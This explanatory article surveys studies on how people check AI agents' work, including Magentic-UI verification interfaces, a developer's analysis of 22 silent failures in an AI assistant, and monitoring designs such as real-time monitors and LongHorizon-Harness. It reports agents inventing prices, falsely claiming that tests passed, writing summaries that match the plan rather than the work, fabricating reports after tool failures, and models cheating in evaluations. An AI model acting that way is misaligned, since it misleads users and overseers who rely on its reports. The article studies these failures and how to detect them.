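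In the aquarium task, the agent had to compare annual passes with daily tickets for two adults and two children over four visits. In six attempts it could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. A $5 error in the price of one child's ticket would change the savings by $20 over four visits without making the total look any less precise.

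The participants found the record of steps wordy and repetitive, and several looked at it only if something in the final answer seemed odd, which cannot catch an error that leaves the answer looking normal. Others noticed a problem but did nothing about it. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

### When the right answer is not settled in advance

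Some of these results were hard to judge because the participants had not decided what they wanted. The aquarium charges different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this, and one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The request did not specify which price to use, so they had to decide after seeing the prices which answer was right.

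Other participants changed their goals because they learned what was available. Some added dishes once they saw the menu, and one asked for a comparison of several restaurants when the first one's website failed. Participants could also lower their standards. One who saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes called this "probably good enough."

Users could not have settled these choices by approving a plan because the choices, like most of the gaps in HiL-Bench, appeared only after the agent had started work. Participants wanted more clarifying questions, and two preferred to get several at once. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every choice would burden users too much.

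The agent often made whichever choice was easiest on the page. It consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it used the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices together. On the Seattle Aquarium site, where visitors have to tick a box to get the resident price, it consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants in the first study noticed the assumption about the aquarium. A list of such assumptions would let users correct them without being interrupted for each one.

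### Three ways to summarize a run

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged answers the agent had already produced. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A short text with citations explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. The third, called Specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had apparently met, followed by the agent's assumptions. In every case, participants could also open the full record.

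Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9 min 2 s |

The ranking is tentative because each display was tested with different questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The scoring also favored the citations. Participants could say they had too little information to decide, and the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two wrong answers shown with each of the other displays.

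The extra time people spent with the list may account for some of its advantage. They went back to the full record eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some found the list confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events, and going back to the record may have helped them find errors they would have missed with a summary that was easier to follow. On average, participants liked the full record least but ranked it best for checking.

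### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process." This is a natural way to judge a colleague, since someone who chooses a sensible method probably also carries it out well, but agents are less consistent. In the aquarium task, the agent could look up the prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract, as a careful person would, and still get the answer wrong by making up one of the prices.

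A sensible process is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers usually come from sensible processes too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks sensible for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should then raise a user's confidence in the answer from 50% to only about 53%. These figures are invented, but participants seem to have given the process much more weight than this.

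This probably explains why the flowchart did worst. A box labeled "read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read them carefully or skipped half of them. But a flowchart can expose a missing step. One participant rejected an answer about family hikes after realizing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

Visible evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because highlighted screenshots seemed to support it, although they showed only what the agent had looked at. For one question in the third study, the agent had to name the Apple directors who had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. It named only one of the three. A user who checked that person's career would find nothing wrong, because the error was leaving out the other two.

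### The final interface found no more errors

For the third study, the researchers attached the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Clicking on an item took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and colored symbols marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI record for the other four.

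| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of how much individual results vary:

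g = correction for small samples × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

When people caught an error, the new interface saved them 41.2 seconds, and their times had a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds. Dividing 41.2 by 61.7 gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means the time went down. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't indicate whether an effect is important or would appear again with other people.

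These results are uncertain. The confidence interval for time runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown, and the one for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain. By a rough calculation, a study would need around 240 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy effect as small as 0.18. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, and that increase is one of several subgroup comparisons, any of which could have produced a striking result by chance.

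The accuracy figure also overstates how much the new interface helped people catch errors. The published averages imply that participants in this sample caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected when using the ordinary record. The new interface may still have saved time.

Higher confidence in missed errors is a worse problem than it looks from the small numbers, because a confident user has less reason to look again. Among participants who missed an error, confidence rose from a little below "moderately confident" to a little below "quite confident". The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were similarly sure of faulty code. Magentic-UI's green check marks may have contributed to the confidence of its users. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the researchers marked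 that requirement as met, so the checklist repeated the agent's mistake in a more convincing form.

The study setting may have hidden some of the interface's benefit. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have made the two interfaces perform more alike. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. A quick way to check the agent's work could be more useful in everyday life, but false reassurance could also do more harm.

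### Who would write the list

The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand, but a product would need software to write them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight recent models can find decisions that users should check. In one test, they deleted conditions from a software project's requirements and asked the models which of the program's behaviors the remaining text left open. The best score was 0.56 out of 1. In another, the models read records of 100 real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected, and had to identify the decision that needed checking. The best score was 0.52. Both scores came from models helped by a program that first organized the evidence.

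An automatic list would therefore probably leave out many important assumptions. Two participants in the third Magentic-UI study reasonably became suspicious when a list was very short, but other users might take a short list to mean that there was little to check.

An agent's closing summary is not enough to show users what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of more than 5,000 coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, and on average a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Some omissions are unavoidable, since a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. But one agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and not run them.

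The summaries were also misleading. When an agent kept to its plan, its summary matched what it had done, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the summary resembled the plan instead of the work. The measure is coarse, because it compares only the order of six broad types of action, but it suggests that users who check a summary against the plan they approved may find that the two match even when the agent did something else.

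Users therefore still need the record of steps, though not all of it. In *HANSEL* (2026), Zhang, Hwang and Nam examined 96 records of web agents at work and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends. Their system picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so a user can see, for example, that the agent searched the wrong city and correct it there. The system found 86.3% of the relevant pages, and in a study with 14 people it reduced time and effort on tasks they completed correctly. Like the Magentic-UI list, it cannot show a page the agent should have opened but didn't.

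### Using short waits to show what the agent has decided

All these displays help after the agent has finished. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines the minute or two that users often spend waiting for an agent. Of the 12 daily users interviewed, ten often watched the agent for mistakes, but most found its reasoning hard to follow. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and several ended up on their phones or social media.

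The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built Sidecar, a panel beside the main chat. An AI model reads the agent's reasoning and output as they appear and lists two kinds of suggestion. Decision cards show choices that the user's request left open, and explore cards contain ideas for later. In the researchers' example, a product manager builds a planner for shared meals, and a card shows the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. The user can ask the panel about the formula and draft a new instruction, but the panel cannot change the agent's work. The cards appear as small text without pop-ups, because the people interviewed did not want software telling them what to do.

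Sixteen people then built small web programs or made videos, once with Sidecar and once without. Waits typically lasted a little over a minute. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They also said their attention drifted less and they made more progress with Sidecar.

Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood the agent's work until they saw the finished screen. The panel shortened the detection delay for these users, which the Magentic-UI lists could not do.

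The evidence that Sidecar improved oversight in general is weaker. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the agent rose from 4.5 to 5 out of 7, and their ratings of how much they noticed choices they had not asked for rose from 5 to 6, but both changes could be due to chance. The researchers planted no errors, so they could not measure how many unwanted decisions people missed. They also did not test the cards separately from the chat, and the chat may have produced much of the benefit. Some participants said they were interested partly because the panel was new, so they might pay less attention to it after a few weeks.

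The panel also made waiting more mentally demanding. The median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. One participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared, and described a loop of thinking ahead. Another, a designer who did not program, got cards about an algorithm she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. A useful list of assumptions has to include the decisions that the particular user cares about, and the agent could not tell from the designer's request which those were.

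## Failures that raised no alarm: 22 incidents in one personal assistant

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies knew that an agent had produced an answer and that they had to judge it. Many agents instead run on a schedule, often overnight. The user sees only the message that arrives in the morning, or has to notice that none came.

The software developer Wei Wu has run a personal AI assistant since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect research papers and news, maintain a store of notes and send digests to the user's phone, using models from eight providers. The system has 4,286 unit tests, each of which checks that a small piece of code behaves as intended, and 827 checks that the system follows its own rules, such as a limit on how many tools the agent gets. Even so, over eight weeks Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed and no usable warning reached a person. Wu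 published an analysis of them in June 2026.

Some of the causes were mundane. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes a new analysis job that the system's records listed as active, although nobody had run the command to schedule it. The job missed two nightly runs and produced no error message because it never started. The user noticed after 48 hours.

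### How a stray character became a platform crisis

Every night, one of the jobs looks for connections among about 290 notes. A model first extracts points of interest from the notes, and then a model combines them into an analysis.

One night, the program that prepares requests for the model crashed on a malformed character in a note copied from the web. It sent an incomplete request, which the next piece of software rejected with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The job wrote its error messages to the same output channel as its results, and the program reading that channel treated everything on it as results, so it saved the error messages where the extracted points should have been.

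The second step gave a model the error messages and asked it to find themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. There was no crisis (the break-in at Hugging Face came later and is unrelated). Wu thinks the model wrote about platform trouble because that was the most likely story to go with a lot of error codes. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

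Wu breaks nearly every incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts it, here the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the error, here the shared output channel. The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing the error. In this incident, nothing checked whether the saved text had come from the notes, and the model's fluent prose hid the last trace of the failed request.

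Separating the three helps in choosing a repair. Cleaning up malformed characters would have prevented this incident, but a request that failed for another reason could have ended the same way. Sending error messages to a separate channel keeps all of them from reaching the second model, and it required changing three characters of code. Wu made other repairs but considers this the decisive one.

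The imaginary invoice firm could fail in a similar way. Suppose the bank's website is down, and the program that downloads payments saves an empty list instead of reporting a problem. The agent treats every invoice as unpaid and sends reminders to every customer, and the accounting program adds late fees to every account. The owner sees only a count of the messages sent. The agent and the accounting program both handled their input correctly, so testing either one alone would not reveal the error.

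*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found similarly long chains when it traced errors through 95 runs, with a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first symptom. Often, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one set of runs, misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for invented facts. The difference is uncertain because only ten cases involved misread observations, but an error based on a real source may well be harder to spot.

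Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help catch errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticized the work. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. Agents that run on the same model may be especially poor at correcting each other because they share blind spots.

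### Five classes of silent failure

Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by how they happened:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Quirks of the platform | An undocumented limit of about 4,000 characters changed how long messages appeared |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | A program looked for a file in three places, but the file was in a fourth |
| Errors lost or stripped of their cause | An alert said "502: Bad Gateway" but not that a free usage quota had run out |
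| Errors rewritten as plausible statements | The false report of a platform crisis |
| Missed operating steps and faulty diagnostic tools | Nobody put a new job on the schedule |

The last class is the largest, with eight incidents. These counts are only a rough guide, because Wu and an AI assistant sorted the incidents and no independent person repeated the sorting. Wu acknowledges that other people might define two or three of the incidents differently. The causal chains are more convincing than the counts, since the code and the incident reports are public.

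### When a model turns an error into a statement

Wu considers the fourth class the most dangerous and unique to systems that use language models. Ordinary software given bad input tends to crash, return nothing or print something garbled, and any of these can alert a user. A language model given the same input can produce a well-written paragraph. Wu calls this "fail-plausible".

Four of the incidents were of this kind. In one, the assistant had stored a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. In another, a model writing the evening digest received a list of real papers relevant to the user's project, with no explanation of why they were included. It inferred that the project had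 made a release and announced one, with a version number that existed only in the project's internal change log.

The remaining incident shows that conventional software can also make a failure look like success, though such software is much less likely than a language model to report a crisis that doesn't exist. When a model failed to write a weekly review, a simple backup program filled the page with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The page looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

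Experiments can show how often models turn errors into false statements, which four incidents cannot. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for values, such as account balances, that it had to look up with a tool that always failed. When the tool's reply had the status "error", the model never misled the user under a typical working prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, it misled the user in up to 45.3% of cases, almost always by presenting an invented or unusable value as the answer. In Wu's system, too, error text had arrived in place of results, with nothing to mark it as a failure.

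As a remedy, Sethi and colleagues tested a short instruction telling the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, depending on whether the tool had returned something usable. It reduced misleading answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. The main experiment used one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The researchers also examined nine agent frameworks, and none told the model what to do when a tool fails.

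Such an instruction helps only if the model can tell that something is wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made tools fail in nine ways across 2,100 runs with four models, and 17.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was 15.3% when a tool refused access, a problem the agents usually reported, and 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Telling agents to report missing data and never make up a value lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but left the rate for partial data at about 40%.

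Incomplete replies did much less harm in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, where the model misled the user in only 3.5% of such cases. The model needed one specific value and could detect that it was missing, whereas a sales table with half its rows missing can still be added up to give a total. The riskiest failures are therefore those that leave something that could pass for an answer. Checking the number of rows would do more to catch them than telling the model to be honest.

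Customer-service agents, like coding agents, make false claims of success. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 9,876 simulated runs. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but in only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer also had to operate part of the system. This may be because a customer who takes part can notice that nothing has changed, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

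### How long the failures lasted

Wu reports delays of between 13 hours and 60 days before somebody noticed a failure. Some of the incidents with a known duration were:

| What failed | Time unnoticed | What hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the user's messages | 13 hours | The system deleted a code word that was the whole reply |
| A new analysis job | 2 days | The job never ran, so it left no log |
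| A filter that could not find its settings | 5 days | The program carried on without the filter |
| A program that watches the other jobs | 7 days | Nothing watched that program |
| Backups to an external drive | 60 days | The diagnostic tools had the same fault |

The range is not quite complete. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage, and a set of faulty checks that went unnoticed for "months".

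The 13-hour failure began when the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as a scratch file. If that file contained any text, the rest of the system had the model answer with a code word when nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code word from outgoing messages, so every reply reached the user empty.

The backups failed because macOS, the computer's operating system, denied scheduled jobs access to the drive. Wu spent several weeks ruling out six other explanations. This took so long partly because macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. The tools now report blocked access separately from empty results.

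None of the failing parts was complicated, and Wu found that the delay in noticing a failure had little to do with the complexity of the code. The longest failures were between components, for example between a program and the operating system, or between the list of jobs and the actual schedule. Unit tests cover the components, but only the combinations somebody thought of. Wu estimates that noticing a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. Earlier detection would therefore save far more time than faster repairs, as it would have at Anthropic, where break-ins went unnoticed for months.

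These delays leave out any failure still hidden when the study ended, so the true delays are probably longer.

### Who noticed

A person found about 70% of the silent failures, which would be roughly 15 of the 22 incidents, by looking at the output as a user would. The clues were remarks such as "this digest looks shallow" or a complaint that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. In an earlier case Wu describes, the user mentioned getting no notifications about new papers for three days. The system had been sending them to a placeholder phone number, while all 692 of its tests at the time passed.

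A fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident, so the tests' share was bound to be close to zero, and the user's 70% does not show that people are better than tests at finding faults in general. If the tests had caught 200 other faults during the same period, the user would have found 15 of 222, or about 7%. Wu gives the shares as rough estimates and notes that this user may have been unusually attentive.

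*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger operation, though with a lower figure. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. These figures include incidents that automated monitors caught, so they are better evidence than the 22 incidents of how much detection depends on people. The higher rate in generative AI services may be partly due to immaturity, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview.

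Wu now spends 30 minutes a week looking at the assistant's output without being allowed to write any code. The review covers unnecessary alerts, slow delivery, how much useful information the messages contain and the quality of replies. It still finds more than the automated checks do. The review takes little time and is worth copying, but Wu has an advantage over most users because a system's developer knows what a digest should look like and which messages should arrive. Someone without that knowledge might notice a missing digest but believe a well-written, false report of a crisis unless they checked an outside source.

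Wu has partly automated the review by having a model criticize the previous day's output. The model has found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code, but it also once reported that a message had been cut off when it had only received a sample of the text. Its reviews need checking too, especially since Advani found that AI judges systematically miss false claims of success.

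### What the rule-based checks could prevent

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the rule-based checks could have done about them:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks would have prevented it | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Existing checks gave a partial early warning | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| The cause was of a kind that no check covered | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat | 13 of 15 (87%) |

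Wu concludes that such checks keep old failures from coming back but don't predict new ones. That conclusion is sensible, but the 0% is weak evidence for it. Wu chose the incidents because they had got past the checks, so a figure close to zero was almost inevitable. The 80% is more informative because it indicates that stricter versions of the same checks would also have missed most of the incidents.

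The 87% figure depends on the judgment of those who wrote the new checks. Anthropic's Claude helped build the system, analyze the incidents and draft the manuscript, so it was not an independent reviewer. Wu offers the public code as a safeguard. The package *openclaw-ontology-engine* contains the checking software, and its description lists the same numbers of rules as the study. This confirms that the software exists but doesn't show that it would have blocked the failures.

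Wu also tested the checks by inserting 16 faults into the system, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected weak points. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu had added new checks in response to the first attempt.

Mistakes have not recurred where Wu turned the lesson into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, although eight weeks is a short time to judge this. By contrast, two days after Wu repaired a missing line of code in one place, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts.

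Passing tests can hide failures in other agent systems too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks (16.5%). The study looked for security problems, so its rate does not apply to an assistant that writes digests.

### Breaking the system on purpose

A check can also be broken without anyone noticing. The program that ran Wu's rule-based checks looked for each check's code under a particular label in a file. For 67 checks, the code was under a different label, so the program ran nothing and recorded a pass for each. In another case, the summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, and reported that every rule held.

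Wu's remedy is to test each new check by introducing the fault it should catch, confirming that the alarm goes off and then removing the fault. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way, after breaking a rule on purpose and seeing a new check still pass. Wu also found checks that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and matched only their own copy of it, and tests whose sample data contained the same wrong assumption as the program. Anthropic's research vendor tested people in a similar way by planting dangerous commands among routine permission prompts.

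A test of an alarm has to check that the alert reaches a person. During the nine-hour outage, three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked both messaging channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A monitoring program wrote a warning in a log but sent no alert, and a restart program reported success without checking that the system was running. The owner of the invoice firm could test an alarm by pausing outgoing reminders, disconnecting the payments download for a few minutes, and waiting for a message to arrive.

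Planting a fault on purpose can show that an alarm catches that fault. It cannot reveal kinds of fault that nobody has imagined, which were the problem in 12 of the 15 incidents Wu reviewed. These tests are safest on a copy of the system, or where the tester can reliably undo the change.

Adding checks also adds places where faults can occur. To prevent jobs from going missing, Wu built a program that compares the list of jobs with the computer's schedule and adds whatever is absent. The list and the schedule recorded job names differently, so the program added a duplicate entry. The duplicate came back three times because every routine audit also changed the schedule. Audits are now allowed only to observe. Before adding a new safeguard, Wu tries to retire an existing one that serves the same purpose.

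## Automated monitors that stop or escalate while the agent works

People found most of the failures in Wu's assistant only by looking at its output. A monitor that runs alongside the agent could stop some errors before the agent produces any output. But a monitor that often escalates to people can wear them out, just as permission prompts do.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, argues for monitors of this kind. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that works on responsible AI development, and the paper's 13 authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub as well as academics and policy researchers. In the proposed design, automated systems monitor an agent's behavior as it happens, flag anomalies, and then either halt the agent or escalate to a person.

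Suppose the invoice firm usually sends about ten reminders a month, and the agent has drafted 31. A monitor could log the unusual number and let the agent continue, which is enough while the messages are only drafts. It could also halt the agent before anything is sent, or ask the owner whether 31 is correct. Asking is better here because only the owner knows. The monitor should act before any reminders go out, since a halt after the fifteenth would leave about half the customers with one.

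### Which tasks need more monitoring

In the proposal, three features determine how much monitoring a task needs. The third is the agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do.

| Feature | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles sensitive financial data, changes critical code | Schedules meetings, summarizes text |
| Reversibility | Sends messages, moves money, deletes records | Works in a test environment |
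| Affordances | Picks and combines its own tools, remembers earlier sessions | Follows a fixed workflow with set tools |

By these criteria the invoice agent needs close monitoring, even if its owner thinks of the job as clerical, because it works with financial data and sends emails that nobody can take back.

The criteria are less helpful for errors that endanger nobody. Summarizing counts as low-stakes, yet Wu's assistant was summarizing notes when it reported a crisis that did not exist. But Partnership on AI treats missing the user's goal as a failure, so a company could reasonably count wasted work among the stakes.

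The proposal calls for checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps, since no single check catches everything. Checks across steps are the most relevant to drift, because each action can look acceptable by itself.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that limits on what agents can do work on their own only if the designers can predict the failures. They are replying to people who think companies should use such limits instead of monitoring. (Srikumar is also the proposal's first author.) Wu's incidents partly support their argument, since most had a type of cause that no existing check covered. But monitoring also requires some idea of what a failure looks like, and the two approaches work well together. After agents in its security tests acted against real people, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused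 its riskiest tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, reassessed how it designs the tests and began monitoring them as they ran.

Monitoring is also expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. Storing every model call and reasoning step would cost too much, and several companies hold parts of the data. A later report from Partnership on AI, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that common agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records monitoring needs.

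Using AI models as monitors takes extra compute. Anthropic's classifiers for harmful model outputs originally added 23% to compute use. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive check only on what the first one flagged. Auto mode in Claude Code divides the work similarly. A lightweight first check only saves compute, so people still have to deal with the alarms that remain.

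### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are errors. A monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct actions. These figures are invented, but they give the following result:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct actions | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |

The monitor judges about 95% of actions correctly, but only about 14% of its alarms are genuine, because correct actions are so much more common than errors. At three minutes per alarm, a person needs almost three hours to check all 58, or about 22 minutes for each error caught. That is worthwhile if an error would otherwise waste half a day, but not if it is as minor as a misplaced comma. A reviewer who finds that six out of seven alarms are false may also start dismissing them unread.

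False alarms are especially disruptive if each one halts the agent. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct actions, a run of 50 correct actions has a 92% chance of being halted at least once, assuming the false alarms are independent. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance falls to 18%.

Anthropic's action classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% at launch, so that rate is realistic for at least one kind of monitor. In the example, it would leave eight genuine alarms and about four false ones. But keeping the rate that low meant the classifier missed more errors, and a monitor for misreadings would probably do worse, since misreadings are harder to recognize than dangerous commands.

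Another solution is to monitor the actions where errors are most common. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were errors, the original monitor would correctly flag 80 of them and raise 45 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. This is a good argument for Srikumar and Nguyen's advice to concentrate monitoring where the risk is. They write that companies now usually choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

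They also warn that reviewing an alarm can take specialist knowledge. When a monitor flags the bank's agent for a possible compliance violation, the reviewer must decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against the client. They compare this with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% report burnout, though alerts are probably not the only cause.

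Tuning a monitor properly requires known errors to test it on. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating by models in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A monitor that can escalate needs a rule for when to do so. A simple one, given here as an illustration, is to ask when

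chance of a misreading × cost of redoing the work > cost of interrupting

If there is a 5% chance that the agent has misread the request, and redoing the work would take 240 minutes, the expected loss is 12 minutes. A question that takes the user three minutes is therefore worth asking, and would be whenever the chance of a misreading is above 1.25% (3/240).

The stakes rise when other systems depend on the work. Suppose the accounting program uses the invoice agent's list to add late fees, and correcting those accounts would take another 360 minutes:

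| Decision | Chance of a misreading | Cost of redoing | Expected loss | Ask a 3-minute question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the reminder | 5% | 20 min | 1 min | No |
| Who gets a reminder | 5% | 240 min | 12 min | Yes |
| Who gets a reminder and a late fee | 5% | 600 min | 30 min | Yes |
| The same, after the owner has confirmed the rule | 0.4% | 600 min | 2.4 min | No |

With the late fees included, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a misreading is above 0.5%. A good time to ask is just before the accounting program reads the list, because the loss from a mistake rises from 240 minutes to 600 after that.

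The agents that Ji and colleagues tested followed only half of this rule, because they responded to vagueness but hardly to the stakes. The software around the agent could account for the stakes, since it can keep a list of which programs use the output.

The rule assumes that the user's answer always resolves the problem, but in Zhou's sessions, 43% of replies to a faulty plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. If only 57% of answers help, asking saves about seven minutes on average instead of 12. That still justifies a three-minute question, but not one that takes 15 minutes of the user's time because it interrupts a meeting. The agent could save that question for later and do work that doesn't depend on the answer in the meantime.

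The chance of a misreading is the hardest number to estimate. An agent that has not noticed a gap will put it near zero, so a company would do better to base the estimate on past corrections to similar tasks. Minutes are also a poor measure of irreversible harm, such as the harm from publishing a customer's private data, so always requiring the agent to ask first is safer than a calculation for such actions.

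### An independent audit after every step

LongHorizon-Harness, which researchers at Alibaba released in August 2026, checks every step instead of waiting for an anomaly. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages what it sees. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LongHorizon-Harness* that in most harnesses, one agent does the work, tracks progress and decides when each part is finished, in a single growing conversation. If the agent wrongly decides that a part is finished, it will build on that mistake in later steps.

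LongHorizon-Harness has three roles: a manager that keeps a record of the task outside the working conversation, an executor that does the work, and an auditor that checks it. One test task was to standardize a document's headings using the interface of LibreOffice, an office program.

The manager begins each step by picking a requirement that is still pending and writing a contract for the executor. It cannot open the document, so it works only from the original task, its own record and earlier audits. The contract states the immediate goal, the completion criteria, the limits on what the executor may do and any relevant earlier findings. The executor starts with a fresh context and has up to 30 minutes to change the document and write a short report. The report does not count as proof that the work is done.

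The auditor then inspects the document with read-only tools. It may use the executor's report to find the right files, but it never sees the executor's reasoning or full log. In the heading task, it examined the document's underlying code and confirmed that all 15 headings had the required style.

The manager can mark a requirement as completed only after a clean audit. It then orders another step, declares the task done, declares it blocked, or asks the user for information or permission. The option to declare a task blocked would have helped an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried eight times to give up on an impossible security test.

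The document scored 0.89 out of 1. The same model working alone in Claude Code scored 0.00 because it edited the document's code directly, although the task required using LibreOffice's interface, and stopped once the headings looked right. Ma and colleagues credit the audit, but the executor had already used the right method, so the auditor only confirmed a good result. The auditor might also struggle to catch a wrong method that leaves a correct file, like the one in the fruit fly experiment, because it never sees the executor's full log.

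### What the tests found

The table compares the results of the model Qwen 3.7-Plus with and without LongHorizon-Harness. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and their number largely determines the cost.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Solved without | Solved with | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Desktop programs and the command line | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
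| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command line only | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long desktop tasks | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

The WeaveBench result, a rise from 59 to 92 of 114 tasks solved, is the most convincing because both versions used the same model and ran on Claude Code. On OSWorld 2.0, the published baseline took one action at a time on the screen, while LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line, which may account for some of the gain. The same caveat applies to Claude Opus 4.7's rise from 7 to 12 of 34 OSWorld tasks.

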